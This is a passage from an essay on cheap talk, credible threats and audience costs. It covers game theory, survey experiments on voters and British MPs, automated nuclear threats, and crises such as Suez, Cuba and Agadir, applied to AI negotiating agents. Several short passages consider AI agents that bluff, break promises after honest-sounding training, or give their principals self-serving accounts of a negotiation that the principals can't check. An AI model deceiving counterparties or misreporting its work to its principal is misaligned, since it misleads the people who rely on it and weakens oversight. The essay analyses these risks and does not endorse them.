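| **1/40 to 1/24** | 3,750 to 6,250 | 4 |

With three messages, the purchasing agent's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) falls from about 43,000 pairs to about 19,000. The wards' agent gains as much, because its average loss is always the purchasing agent's plus a constant. Equilibria with one or two messages also exist, so the two agents could settle on a worse one. A hospital that runs both agents could reduce the margin that the wards' agent seeks, and a fourth message would become possible if that margin fell below 6,250 pairs.

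*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which cheap talk, even between adversaries, can change what they believe about each other's intentions. Besides giving way or refusing, a threatened state can look for allies, arm or strike first. One explanation for the result is that a threat may provoke these responses, and a state that cares little about the dispute has less reason to run that risk. Likewise, if the second hospital could respond to a threat by finding another partner, an agent with no other offer would have a reason not to threaten to leave.

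### Talk about what one is going to do

People also use cheap talk to announce plans, which, unlike abilities, the speaker can still change. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is **self-committing** if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two friends want to eat together and one tells the other, "I'm off to Eatery 2". Her message passes both tests because she wants to go there if he is going, and she doesn't want him to go there without her.

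A promise to work hard on a joint project fails both tests if each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. The second hospital's agent also fails them when it promises to pass on the first hospital's share of the rebate. The agent wants the money whether or not it intends to share it, and once it has the money, it does better by keeping it.

The stag hunt passes one test and fails the other. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, must each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes two people, or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first:

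| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both outcomes in which they hunt the same animal are stable. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she should hunt stag, because 9 is better than 8. The message is therefore self-committing. But Artemis would also want Calliope to believe it if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then catch 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that an agreement to hunt stag therefore gives no information about what either hunter will do. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Artemis will do the same, and if Aumann is right, the message should not make her any surer.

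Farrell and Rabin thought the objection was strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if Artemis has already chosen what to hunt when she speaks, but less clearly so if she speaks before choosing.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students, play for money over ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one player could send a note stating an intended move. When the sender wrote the note before choosing, 95% of notes announced the cooperative move, and both players then made it in 282 of 315 cases. Without notes, pairs reached that outcome between 13% and 21% of the time, depending on the payoffs. When the sender had to choose before writing, the results were erratic and not very different from those without notes. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting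 always earns a player more, 79% of notes promised cooperation, but only 12% of the senders who promised it cooperated.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reported results closer to Aumann's view. Both players sent messages. When each stood to gain by misleading the other, pairs who had both announced the cooperative move made it only half the time, according to Charness's summary. In a version where a player who chose the safe move did not care what the other did, such pairs made it 96% of the time. Messages still helped in the first game, where players cooperated 42% of the time with them and 19% without. Together, the two experiments suggest that Aumann was right about the incentive to mislead but wrong to conclude that people would ignore the messages.

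An AI agent whose operator has fixed its move before negotiations begin is like Charness's players who chose their move before writing their message. The counterparty usually can't tell whether the agent's move was fixed in advance.

### Being believed next time

Talk can also be credible because the sender wants to be believed in later negotiations. Suppose the two hospitals negotiate regularly, and the first has its $60,000 offer from another distributor in one negotiation out of five. If the second hospital learns nothing from the agent's claim to have that offer, holding out for an even split brings it $50,000 four times in five and nothing otherwise, an average of $40,000. Accepting the demand for $70,000 brings it only $30,000, so it should hold out.

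If the second hospital trusts the agent, a true claim earns the first hospital $70,000 instead of $60,000. This happens in one negotiation in five, so trust is worth an average of $2,000 per negotiation. A lie that the second hospital believes gains the first hospital $20,000 immediately. If every lie is discovered and ends the trust for good, honesty earns more than lying only when more than ten negotiations remain. If only half of lies are discovered, more than twenty must remain.

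Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and judges them by its record. A sender builds credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and this can sustain long relationships without a binding contract. Sobel also identifies situations in which a sender gains by exploiting a good reputation. In the hospital example, this happens when ten or fewer negotiations remain. It would also happen if a single contract were fifty times the usual size, making a lie worth $1 million. A record of honesty in small deals is therefore weak evidence of honesty in a large one.

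The second hospital can punish a lie without any public by going back to the babbling equilibrium, in which it ignores the agent's claims. This also hurts the hospital, because it will sometimes drive away an agent that really had another offer, so it may be tempted to forgive.

Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, ask whether a long-lived sender facing a series of short-lived receivers can do as well through reputation as by committing to a rule for its messages. They find that it can do so only if the best rule is honest. Reputation therefore cannot fully replace a signalling rule like the one Sawada and colleagues propose, in which a defender could profit from signals that mean the reverse of what one would expect.

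Reputation can keep an AI agent honest only if the counterparty can recognise the agent when they meet again, lies come to light, and somebody on the agent's side cares about later negotiations. A language model may keep no memory from one conversation to the next, but the principal still bears the loss when nobody believes its agent. An operator who can abandon a discredited agent and start another under a new name has much less to lose.

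### A reputation for honest diplomacy

The political scientist Anne Sartori has applied the idea of a reputation for honesty, as distinct from a reputation for resolve, to relations between states. A government that admits it will not fight over an island, and then gives the island up, looks weak but has told the truth. If it threatens to fight and then gives way, other governments have reason to doubt its next threat, even one it would carry out. It may therefore do better to concede some disputes openly so that others will believe its threats when the stakes are higher.

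The audience here is other governments. Unlike voters, they don't need to care about the leader's conduct for its own sake. They need to remember it, use it to predict what he will do next, and tell a bluff from a change of circumstances, which is hard when the reasons for a retreat are secret.

Many counterparties may meet an AI agent only once, so they would need to tell one another about its record. They would also have to decide whose record it is. If a thousand firms run agents on the same underlying model, a lie by one firm's agent may be evidence about the model, about that firm's instructions, or about both. Pooling all the records would give each firm a reason to lie, because the other 999 would share the damage, while keeping them separate would discard any evidence about the model.

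### A cost in the lie itself

A sender may dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than theory allows for self-interested players, and infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. The economist Navin Kartik models such senders in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. His assumption that lying is costly falls between those of two older groups of models, one in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, and another, including Crawford and Sobel's, in which lying is free.

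In the deterrence example, a lying cost of 2.4 would stop an unresolved defender from bluffing, as a sunk cost of 2.4 did, whereas an audience cost had to reach 6. A resolved defender would bear no lying cost, since its threat is true, and would keep the whole 6.4. A liar bears the lying cost when it speaks, so the cost gives an unresolved defender no new reason to fight later.

Small lying costs have much less effect. If half of all defenders are resolved, a free threat is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender even when all unresolved defenders bluff, so they would all still bluff at any lying cost below 0.8. In Kartik (2003), *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, the sender has one free channel and another in which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks, the results approach those of pure cheap talk.

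Charness cites a model by Hurkens in which a sender who pays to send a message, however little, always gets the outcome it prefers. He infers that in a stag hunt, even slight discomfort at sending a false message would lead both players to hunt the stag. A weak aversion to lying may therefore be enough when two agents mainly need to coordinate, but it will not make a threat credible.

### Honesty instilled by training

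A developer might train a model to avoid false statements even when a lie would benefit its principal. This disposition could act as a lying cost, whether or not the model feels anything. It would have to outweigh the $20,000 that a successful lie earns in the hospital example, and the counterparty would need reason to believe that the agent had it.

Suppose three-quarters of purchasing agents are honest in this way and the rest always claim to have another offer. In twenty negotiations, the second hospital hears four true claims and four false ones. Holding out brings it an average of $25,000, so it does better to accept $30,000. If only a quarter of agents are honest, it hears four true claims and twelve false ones, and holding out brings an average of $37,500. The hospital then does better to hold out, even though some of the agents it refuses are honest and do have another offer.

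On average, a principal gains $2,000 more per negotiation from an agent that counterparties know to be honest than from one that nobody believes. It gains far more from a dishonest agent that they believe is honest, which gets $70,000 every time. Operators therefore have reason to advertise an honest model and then undermine it, for instance by telling it to bluff or quietly replacing it. A counterparty needs to know which model it is dealing with, how that model behaves when told to deceive, and whether the operator has altered it.

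The disposition must also last. A lying cost does not protect against type shift, because an agent that meant its promise was not lying, even if its operator replaces the agent before the promise is due.

One objection is that training may shape what a model says more than what it does. A grader can judge a sentence immediately but may never see what the agent does with a payment weeks later. Training might then produce a model that writes careful, honest-sounding promises but has no particular tendency to keep them. Its promises would look the same as those of a model that does tend to keep them, so the counterparty would learn nothing from them.

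When an agent reports a fact, such as whether it has another offer, saying it is the whole act, so training on statements addresses the right behaviour. A developer can set up negotiations in which it knows the true answer and lying would get a better price, then penalise the lies. Promises are harder because they depend on what the agent does later. But an AI agent also acts through its outputs, such as an instruction to a bank, so a developer can grade the whole episode from the promise to the payment. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models keep their promises. An agent that keeps its promises in tests might still break them when the sum is much larger than any in its training, or when its operator tells it to withhold the payment.

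## Experiments with people: voters, players and members of parliament

In the formal models, the penalty for backing down is a number that both sides know. In a real dispute, an audience can make a threat credible only if it would punish a retreat and the other side expects it to. Political scientists have tested both conditions by presenting invented crises to voters, players in games and legislators. Two of them have also tested what happens when a leader leaves a computer to carry out a threat, which is the closest these experiments come to an agent with no public.

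### Whether voters punish a retreat

The penalty voters impose for an empty threat is hard to measure from historical cases. A leader who expects to be punished for an empty threat has good reason not to make one, so the cases that would have brought the most severe punishment seldom occur. A survey avoids this problem by inventing the case. The researcher writes two versions of a short story about a foreign crisis. In one, the president threatens to send troops and then doesn't. In the other, he stays out from the start. Each respondent reads one version, picked at random, and says whether they approve of the president. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in approval larger than chance would produce must come from the broken threat.

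Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, built experiments of this type into opinion surveys and reported the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions. It grew with the level of escalation, which fits Fearon's assumption that the longer a leader stays in a public confrontation, the harder it is to leave. It also appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on government policy.

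Tomz also found preliminary evidence that citizens punish a retreat because they care about the international reputation of the country or its leader. A principal that is not a public can have the same motive, as the first hospital does when it negotiates regularly with the second.

### What the penalty is for

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that voters can punish a leader both for inconsistency, which is the audience cost of the original theory, and for belligerence, which is threatening force in the first place.

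Suppose 60% of voters approve of a president who says nothing and stays out, and 40% approve of one who makes a threat and then stays out. If 8 points of the 20-point gap are a penalty for making the threat, only 12 are a penalty for breaking his word. He has already lost the 8 points by the time he decides whether to fight, so only the 12 that depend on that decision tie his hands. The 8 points are a sunk cost. They may show that he is resolved, because a president who cared little about the dispute might not have accepted them, but they give him no new reason to fight.

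The proportions depend on who is judging. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency damages a country's reputation, and doves that belligerence does. A president who relies on dovish voters therefore loses more approval by making a threat and gains less credibility from it.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) adds incompetence to the list of reasons for disapproval and argues that the stories in earlier surveys mixed several of these reasons. A president who threatens and then retreats may seem not to have thought the matter through. A voter who disapproves of his poor judgment may not care whether the country keeps its word, and might forgive a retreat that looked sensible.

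Even a pure penalty for inconsistency must be compared with the support a leader may lose by keeping their word. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that Tomz did not make this comparison, so it was unclear how much voters make a democratic leader's threats credible. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured the president's approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

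Comparing backing down with fighting can reverse the conclusion. In the example, the president has 52% approval after making the threat and would have 40% after backing down. If war would lower his approval by 15 points, to 37%, he would be more popular if he backed down, despite the audience cost. An adversary who knew this would have no reason to believe him. Similarly, in the glove negotiation, the first hospital would give up $50,000 by walking away with no other offer, so its agent's threat to walk away would be believable only if the penalty for accepting an even split were above $50,000.

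### Excuses, and broken promises to stay out

Leaders who retreat usually give a reason. In a 2012 article on when backing down is the right decision, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president faced a smaller penalty for retreating if he said that new information had changed his mind.

*Backing Out Or Backing In* (2015) extended the test to a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Respondents punished him too, so they disliked inconsistency itself, not only weakness. They punished a dropped threat more heavily than a broken promise to stay out, but the difference narrowed when the president cited new information, which reduced the penalty for the dropped threat more.

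Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise of restraint to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. The survey suggests that voters mind a broken promise of restraint to some extent, but it shows that they mind it less than an empty threat.

*Is There a Trump Effect* examined whether loyal supporters would excuse a leader who failed to carry out a threat. Donald Trump had claimed that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. In the experiment, his own party's voters and his opponents' voters punished him about equally for not following through, and a justification again reduced the penalty.

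Voters have good reason to forgive a leader who backs down after learning something new, since otherwise he might fight a war over a mistake. But a leader who was bluffing can also claim to have learned something new, and voters often can't check. An adversary who foresees this excuse should count only on the reduced penalty, which is a problem for the theory. The principal of an AI agent would have the same difficulty checking excuses, perhaps a worse one, because it may hear about the negotiation mainly from the agent. If the agent reports that compromise was wise because the other side's finances were weaker than expected, the principal may have no other account to compare with it.

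### From disapproval to a leader's decision

Survey respondents say what they think moments after reading about a crisis, whereas the election that could remove a leader may come years later and depend mostly on other things. They also read a plain statement that the president made a threat and then backed down. Real voters have to notice the threat, remember it and recognise the retreat when the government describes it as something else. Random assignment gives good evidence that a penalty exists and that certain details raise or lower it, but much weaker evidence about how large the penalty would be outside the survey.

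A threat can be credible even if voters never remove a leader, as long as the leader fears they might. Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this idea with members of the Israeli parliament. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the legislators were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. This supports the claim that public opinion affects political decisions, although the legislators, too, were answering questions about an imaginary case.

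Some leaders don't behave as if the penalty worried them. On 1 December 2018, President Trump postponed a threatened tariff increase on Chinese goods until at least early March, and by 25 February he had extended the deadline indefinitely. *Trade Rage* treats his persistent public threats, some carried out and others dropped, as a puzzle for the theory, given the evidence that dropping a threat lowers a leader's approval. The penalty may be too small to matter much to such a leader, or he may expect to explain the retreat away. Either would make his next threat less informative than the surveys imply.

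### How much cost it takes to be believed

An audience that would punish a bluff helps the sender only if the other side takes it into account. Quek tested this directly, along with the other three kinds of cost, in the paper that set out all four. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek left the countries unnamed so that opinions about real ones would not affect the answers.

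Each person read about one kind of cost at one of three levels: 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 0 meant "costless" and 10 meant "extremely costly". In the tied-hands version, for example, X would pay the cost only if it failed to carry out its threat. In the reducible-cost version, X had already paid and would get everything back if it carried out the threat. Respondents then judged how likely X was to keep its word if Z stayed put, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The costs were hypothetical, and the respondents judged the dispute as onlookers with nothing at stake. Their average ratings were:

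| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment cost** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible cost** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With both sunk costs and tied hands, a threat with a cost of 10 was more believable than a free one, but a cost of 2 made no significant difference. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Respondents knew that X had chosen a cost of 2 when it could have accepted 10. The result also fits the deterrence model, in which a very small penalty does nothing to stop bluffing.

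Installment costs had the least effect. Even a cost of 10 did not make a threat significantly more credible than a free one, and Quek suggests that people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised credibility with every increase, including from 0 to 2.

The first column of the table is a reason to be careful with that last result. At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same free threat, so their ratings should be about the same. Instead they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, with about 140 people in each group. That difference, from wording alone, is larger than the effect of a cost of 10 in three of the four versions. At a cost of 2, the reducible version was rated 4.04 and the tied-hands version 4.18, so the small reducible cost looks effective mainly because the free threat it is compared with scored so low.

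X also has the same incentive in both versions. If Z refuses to withdraw and X gives way, X ends up 2 worse off than if it had fought, whether it forfeits a payment already made or incurs a new penalty. Quek conjectures that the prospect of recovering money may be especially persuasive, citing psychological research in which people take greater risks to recover a loss, and leaves the question to later work. If he is right, that would favour making an agent pay a deposit over threatening it with a fine, but the experiment can't separate the effect of advance payment from the effect of the wording.

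Quek had earlier run signalling games in which the players' own earnings were at stake, one over the internet and one in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He randomly assigned some senders high resolve. The signal cost 2, which was in theory enough that only resolved senders would pay for it. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid, even though paying was evidence of resolve.

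A free threat deterred 51% of the people who received one online and 56% of those who received one in the laboratory. In the later survey, 54% of people who read about a free threat in the sunk-cost version thought it credible. The threats may have persuaded these people, but some may have expected the threatening side to fight anyway. The survey can't separate these explanations because every respondent read about a threat of some kind.

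In other survey experiments, Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that sinking costs and tying hands both made a threat more credible. Quek reports that senior officials and politicians in their research responded much as the general public did. There is therefore fairly consistent evidence that people believe costly threats more than free ones when the cost is high and stated plainly. There is less support from experiments in which receivers have to work out for themselves what a cost means.

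### A threat handed to a computer

A public can punish a leader for backing down, but the leader still has to decide whether to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this is a particular weakness of nuclear threats. A government can put its forces on alert, make public threats or give junior officers the authority to launch, but a human being must still choose to fire. Firing at a country that can retaliate would be close to suicide, so the threat remains doubtful. A computer has no such reluctance unless its programmers build it in. They quote Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". An automated launch system would therefore come close to committing a government to fire, much as throwing the steering wheel out of the car commits a driver in a game of chicken.

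The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimeter, but real cases of automated nuclear coercion are lacking, so Schwartz and Horowitz invented a scenario. It is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

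One group of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Another read that he had also announced a completely automated response, in which a computer would make the final decision and Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. To measure the threat's credibility, the experiment asked everyone to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line. To measure its effectiveness, it asked whether they would support Britain joining its allies in crossing the line.

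In September 2023, 800 British citizens took part through the survey platform Prolific. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. In that case, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept the decision. The automated threat still failed to persuade many respondents, since between 42% and 47% supported crossing the red line, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's obligation to defend Estonia and to some respondents' suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

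They leave readers to decide whether the scenario was a hard test or an easy one. Britain has promised to defend Estonia and has its own nuclear weapons, and Putin had not carried out his earlier nuclear threats over Ukraine. These facts should make people less willing to give way. But Russia had built an automated system before and had accepted enormous losses in Ukraine.

Besides automating the launch decision, the automated version included an additional public announcement by Putin, which might make a retreat more embarrassing for him, and described more precisely what would set off a launch. Some of the 12.3 points may come from these differences. A version in which Putin announced equally precise conditions but kept the decision himself would have separated their effects from that of automation.

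Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated threats to have drawbacks for the country that made them. They predicted that the public would feel more threatened, want more military spending and be less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. None of these changed significantly, possibly because any nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that they could hardly become more alarmed.

Respondents did become more afraid of accidents. Automating the system raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the red line, by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might also encourage the target to back down.

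A threat works by making it safer to comply than to resist. If automation raises the risk of a launch by about 12 points when NATO attacks and by about 13 when it does not, holding back is no safer relative to attacking than it was before. Fear of an accident is a reason to give way only if giving way would lead Russia to switch the system off. Opposition to crossing the red line rose anyway, so respondents may have assumed Russia would do that, or they may have recoiled from a more frightening crisis.

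For an AI agent, the equivalent of an accident is a misreading. A purchasing agent that automatically breaks off talks when it receives an offer below its limit might also do so after misreading a delivery charge as a price cut. The other side therefore risks the talks ending even if it intends to agree.

In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the British public. They removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include a way to override it. The automated threat was again more credible. The difference in willingness to cross the red line was in the same direction as before but was not statistically significant. A threat may deter more when people believe that nobody can intervene, but one nonsignificant result is weak evidence for this.

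### Members of Parliament

Ordinary citizens do not decide whether to go to war. Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public and found that the two groups generally respond to a change in the story in the same way. But research on nuclear weapons has found fairly large gaps between politicians' and the public's basic support for using them. In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz therefore put the second version of their story to 117 members of the British Parliament through the polling company YouGov.

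Because they had so few participants, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both the automated and the non-automated threat, in random order. This makes a difference easier to detect, because each MP's answers about one threat are compared with the same MP's answers about the other. It also lets MPs see which detail has changed, and some may guess what the researchers expect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports the method despite this concern.

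The MPs thought the two threats equally credible, putting the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line at about 39% in both cases. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing it when the threat was automated. They also did not see a significantly greater risk of accidents with the automated threat, perhaps because they had more faith than the public in the testing such a system would undergo.

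In the public surveys, the machine seemed to work by making people think a launch was more likely. This cannot explain the MPs' answers, and Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations.

Schwartz and Horowitz first suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat. The technology was unfamiliar, and nobody can bargain or reason with a computer as they could with Putin. Given this uncertainty, some MPs may have chosen the course that made a catastrophe less likely. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the loss from being wrong would be infinite.

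This explanation works only if the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself, or thought that an automated launch might be worse than one ordered by Putin. Someone who simply weighs each outcome by its probability would find a confident estimate of 39% and a shaky estimate of 39% equally bad. The MPs were asked only about the use of at least one weapon, so an MP might have expected a single warning shot from Putin and a much larger attack from a machine, and still have given the same answer for both.

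They also suggest that MPs may have found it easier to justify a retreat. An MP who votes to let Russia keep part of Estonia has to explain this to voters, and an unprecedented automated system may be a better explanation than yet another threat from Putin. This applies Levendusky and Horowitz's finding about new information to the country receiving the threat. If so, the automated system would work by reducing the audience costs that the other side's leaders face for giving in, without making Russia any more likely to fire.

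If automated threats move people because of uncertainty, they should lose force as people get used to the technology. If they work by giving the target an excuse, they depend on the target having someone to answer to. A human buyer could tell her manager that the supplier's system would not go below a certain price and that there was nobody to argue with. An AI buyer could report the same thing to its principal, but the excuse would affect the outcome only if the agent's instructions or training made its choices depend on how the principal would judge the deal.

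The survey cannot show which explanation is correct, since it did not ask the MPs how sure they were or how they would defend their decision. With only 117 people, the experiment could also have missed a true difference in credibility of a few points, which might account for part of the nine points.

### Knowing that the system is on

All respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order to the Russian military. In 2023, those who read about the automated threat also read that the agencies had confirmed the launch system had been turned on. Schwartz and Horowitz included these confirmations to compare both kinds of threat in a strong form. They leave to later research what happens when the target is unsure whether the system exists.

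A government would have a reason to lie about having such a system, because if people believed the claim, it would gain the benefit of the threat without the danger of an accidental war. Political leaders might also be reluctant to give up control, which makes the claim less plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that people must design the system, activate it and refrain from overriding it. They suggest that a government could support its claim with a demonstration or test, with public statements that would expose it to audience costs, or with private messages to the target. They say the argument works only if the target thinks the claim might be true.

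The size of the effect depends on how much the target doubts that the system is on. Suppose respondents weigh the two possibilities, on and off, by their likelihood. If they were certain that it was on, they would put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 points higher than for an ordinary threat, as in the 2023 survey. The increase would be about 6 points if they thought there was an even chance that it was on, and about 2.5 points if they thought there was one chance in five. These figures also assume that a false claim would do no harm, but a target that thought Putin was bluffing about the machine might trust his other threats less, and the effect could disappear.

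Automation was supposed to make a threat credible without relying on a leader's fear of embarrassment. But if the leader supports the threat with public statements, and the target believes in the machine only because the leader would be embarrassed to have lied about it, the threat's credibility still depends partly on an audience.

An AI purchasing agent is already a machine, so the first hospital could claim that its agent cannot accept less than $70,000. The second hospital cannot see the agent's settings and has no intelligence agency to confirm the claim. The evidence from Britain therefore applies to a purchasing agent only once there is a reliable way to show outsiders which settings are in force and who can change them.

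Even then, the effect might be smaller. Putting a computer in charge of the decision to fire is an extraordinary step for a nuclear power, and much of its impact on the public may have come from how extraordinary it was. Letting software negotiate the price of gloves is routine for a hospital, so another hospital would learn very little from it about the first one's resolve.

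## The historical record of leaders' threats

In surveys, people disapprove of empty threats that researchers describe to them. Scholars have looked in real crises for this disapproval, for leaders who feared it, and for adversaries who counted on it. They have found little evidence of any of these, but audience cost theory predicts that some of it will be missing.

### Why a strong penalty leaves few traces

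In *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), the political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out that leaders who would be punished severely for an empty threat seldom make one. The historical record may therefore contain mostly light penalties. The survey experiments were designed to avoid this problem.

The deterrence example shows how misleading this can be. In 100 disputes, half of them with a resolved defender, the model gives these results:

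| Penalty for backing down | Empty threats made | Penalties actually paid | Challengers who stay away after a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| **3** | 10 | about 6 | 43% |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 60% |

A historian who counted punished leaders would conclude that the smallest penalty mattered most, although it deterred no more challengers than a statement that carried no penalty. The count would include no leader who suffered the largest penalty, so that penalty would seem not to exist.

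Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think this argument goes too far. They reply that the theory allows no effect unless leaders risk punishment. The last row of the table is a counterexample, since everyone who makes the threat would carry it out and so risks nothing, yet the threat works. Their stronger reply is that leaders do sometimes drop threats, and historians can see what happened to those leaders afterwards. Historians can also read what leaders said in private while they were deciding, which is why Schultz recommended tracing the reasoning inside individual crises.

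### Suez, 1956

Snyder and Borghard reviewed the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and chose those that audience cost theory should most easily explain. They found no clear case in which the public opposed fighting before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying it out, which would have been the clearest evidence for the theory.

Suez came closest to a fair test, because the threat was explicit. In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had been running. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which it did on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both sides 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene with whatever strength was necessary if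 Egypt refused. Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut Britain off from dollars and credit when the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and began to withdraw.

Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, abandoned a public ultimatum within about a week, and voters didn't seem to mind. In September 1956, 49% of the British public had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, and 34% had approved. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of the Suez crisis. He resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29% in July 1956 to 39% the following March. The Labour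 opposition attacked Eden for using force, and a few hawkish Conservatives attacked him for stopping. Neither group made much of the difference between what he had said and what he did.

Public opinion also affected Nasser, but Eden's accountability to voters made his threat less believable, which is the opposite of what Fearon predicted. According to Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing films of an antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square.

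Suez has weaknesses as a test. Britain and France wanted a pretext to seize the canal, so they had no reason to hope that Nasser would give in. The case is therefore better evidence on whether voters punish a dropped threat than on whether an ultimatum can coerce. American pressure also gave Eden an excuse for backing down. As Snyder and Borghard acknowledge, a leader's approval may hold steady after a retreat and still be lower than it would have been without one.

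### Cuba, Iran and a public that was already angry

In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials worried about punishment at home. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba, and he later learned that it was already doing so. After he announced a naval blockade, his brother Robert told him he would have been impeached if he had done nothing, and Kennedy agreed.

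Snyder and Borghard don't count the Cuban missile crisis as a clear case of audience costs, because 70% of Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba before Kennedy warned anybody. Voters who wanted the missiles gone might have punished him for tolerating them even if he had said nothing. His warning also left him room. McNamara pointed out in private that the government had said only that it would act, and that surveillance and a blockade might count as acting. Khrushchev, the foreign target of the warning, showed little sign of understanding audience costs. He went ahead even though his foreign minister had told him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States.

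President Carter suffered politically for his handling of Iran after students there seized American diplomats in November 1979. But by March 1980, 60% of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action, and he did not threaten military action until April. A rescue mission failed a week later. Snyder and Borghard found complaints that he was weak and incompetent, but no direct complaint that he had broken his word to Iran.

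Snyder and Borghard's definition of an audience cost covers only the penalty for inconsistency. Schelling's union leaders tied their hands differently, by persuading their members that a low offer was a bad deal. A leader who convinces the public that a disputed border is worth fighting for has tied his own hands in the same way, even if nobody cares about consistency. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, may have done this in 1959 when he published his angry correspondence with China over their Himalayan border. Snyder and Borghard reply that Nehru was a hawk and had bound himself only to a policy he already favoured.

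### Agadir, 1911, and the defenders' reply

The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) and also found little sign that audience costs mattered. One of these crises began in July 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to press France for compensation as the French took control of Morocco. In response, David Lloyd George, a senior British minister, publicly warned Germany in a speech at the Mansion House in London.

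Trachtenberg argues, in a passage quoted in the reading notes *Audience costs*, that in giving the speech "the goal was simply to make it clear" that British leaders would fight if Germany demanded too much. He doesn't think they were trying to tie their own hands by making retreat impossible, though the speech can easily be read that way.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objects to Trachtenberg's similar explanation of Britain's confrontation with Russia in 1878. A government that wants to show that it is willing to fight faces the problem that signalling theory describes, because a bluffing government would want to look willing too. The same objection applies to Lloyd George's speech.

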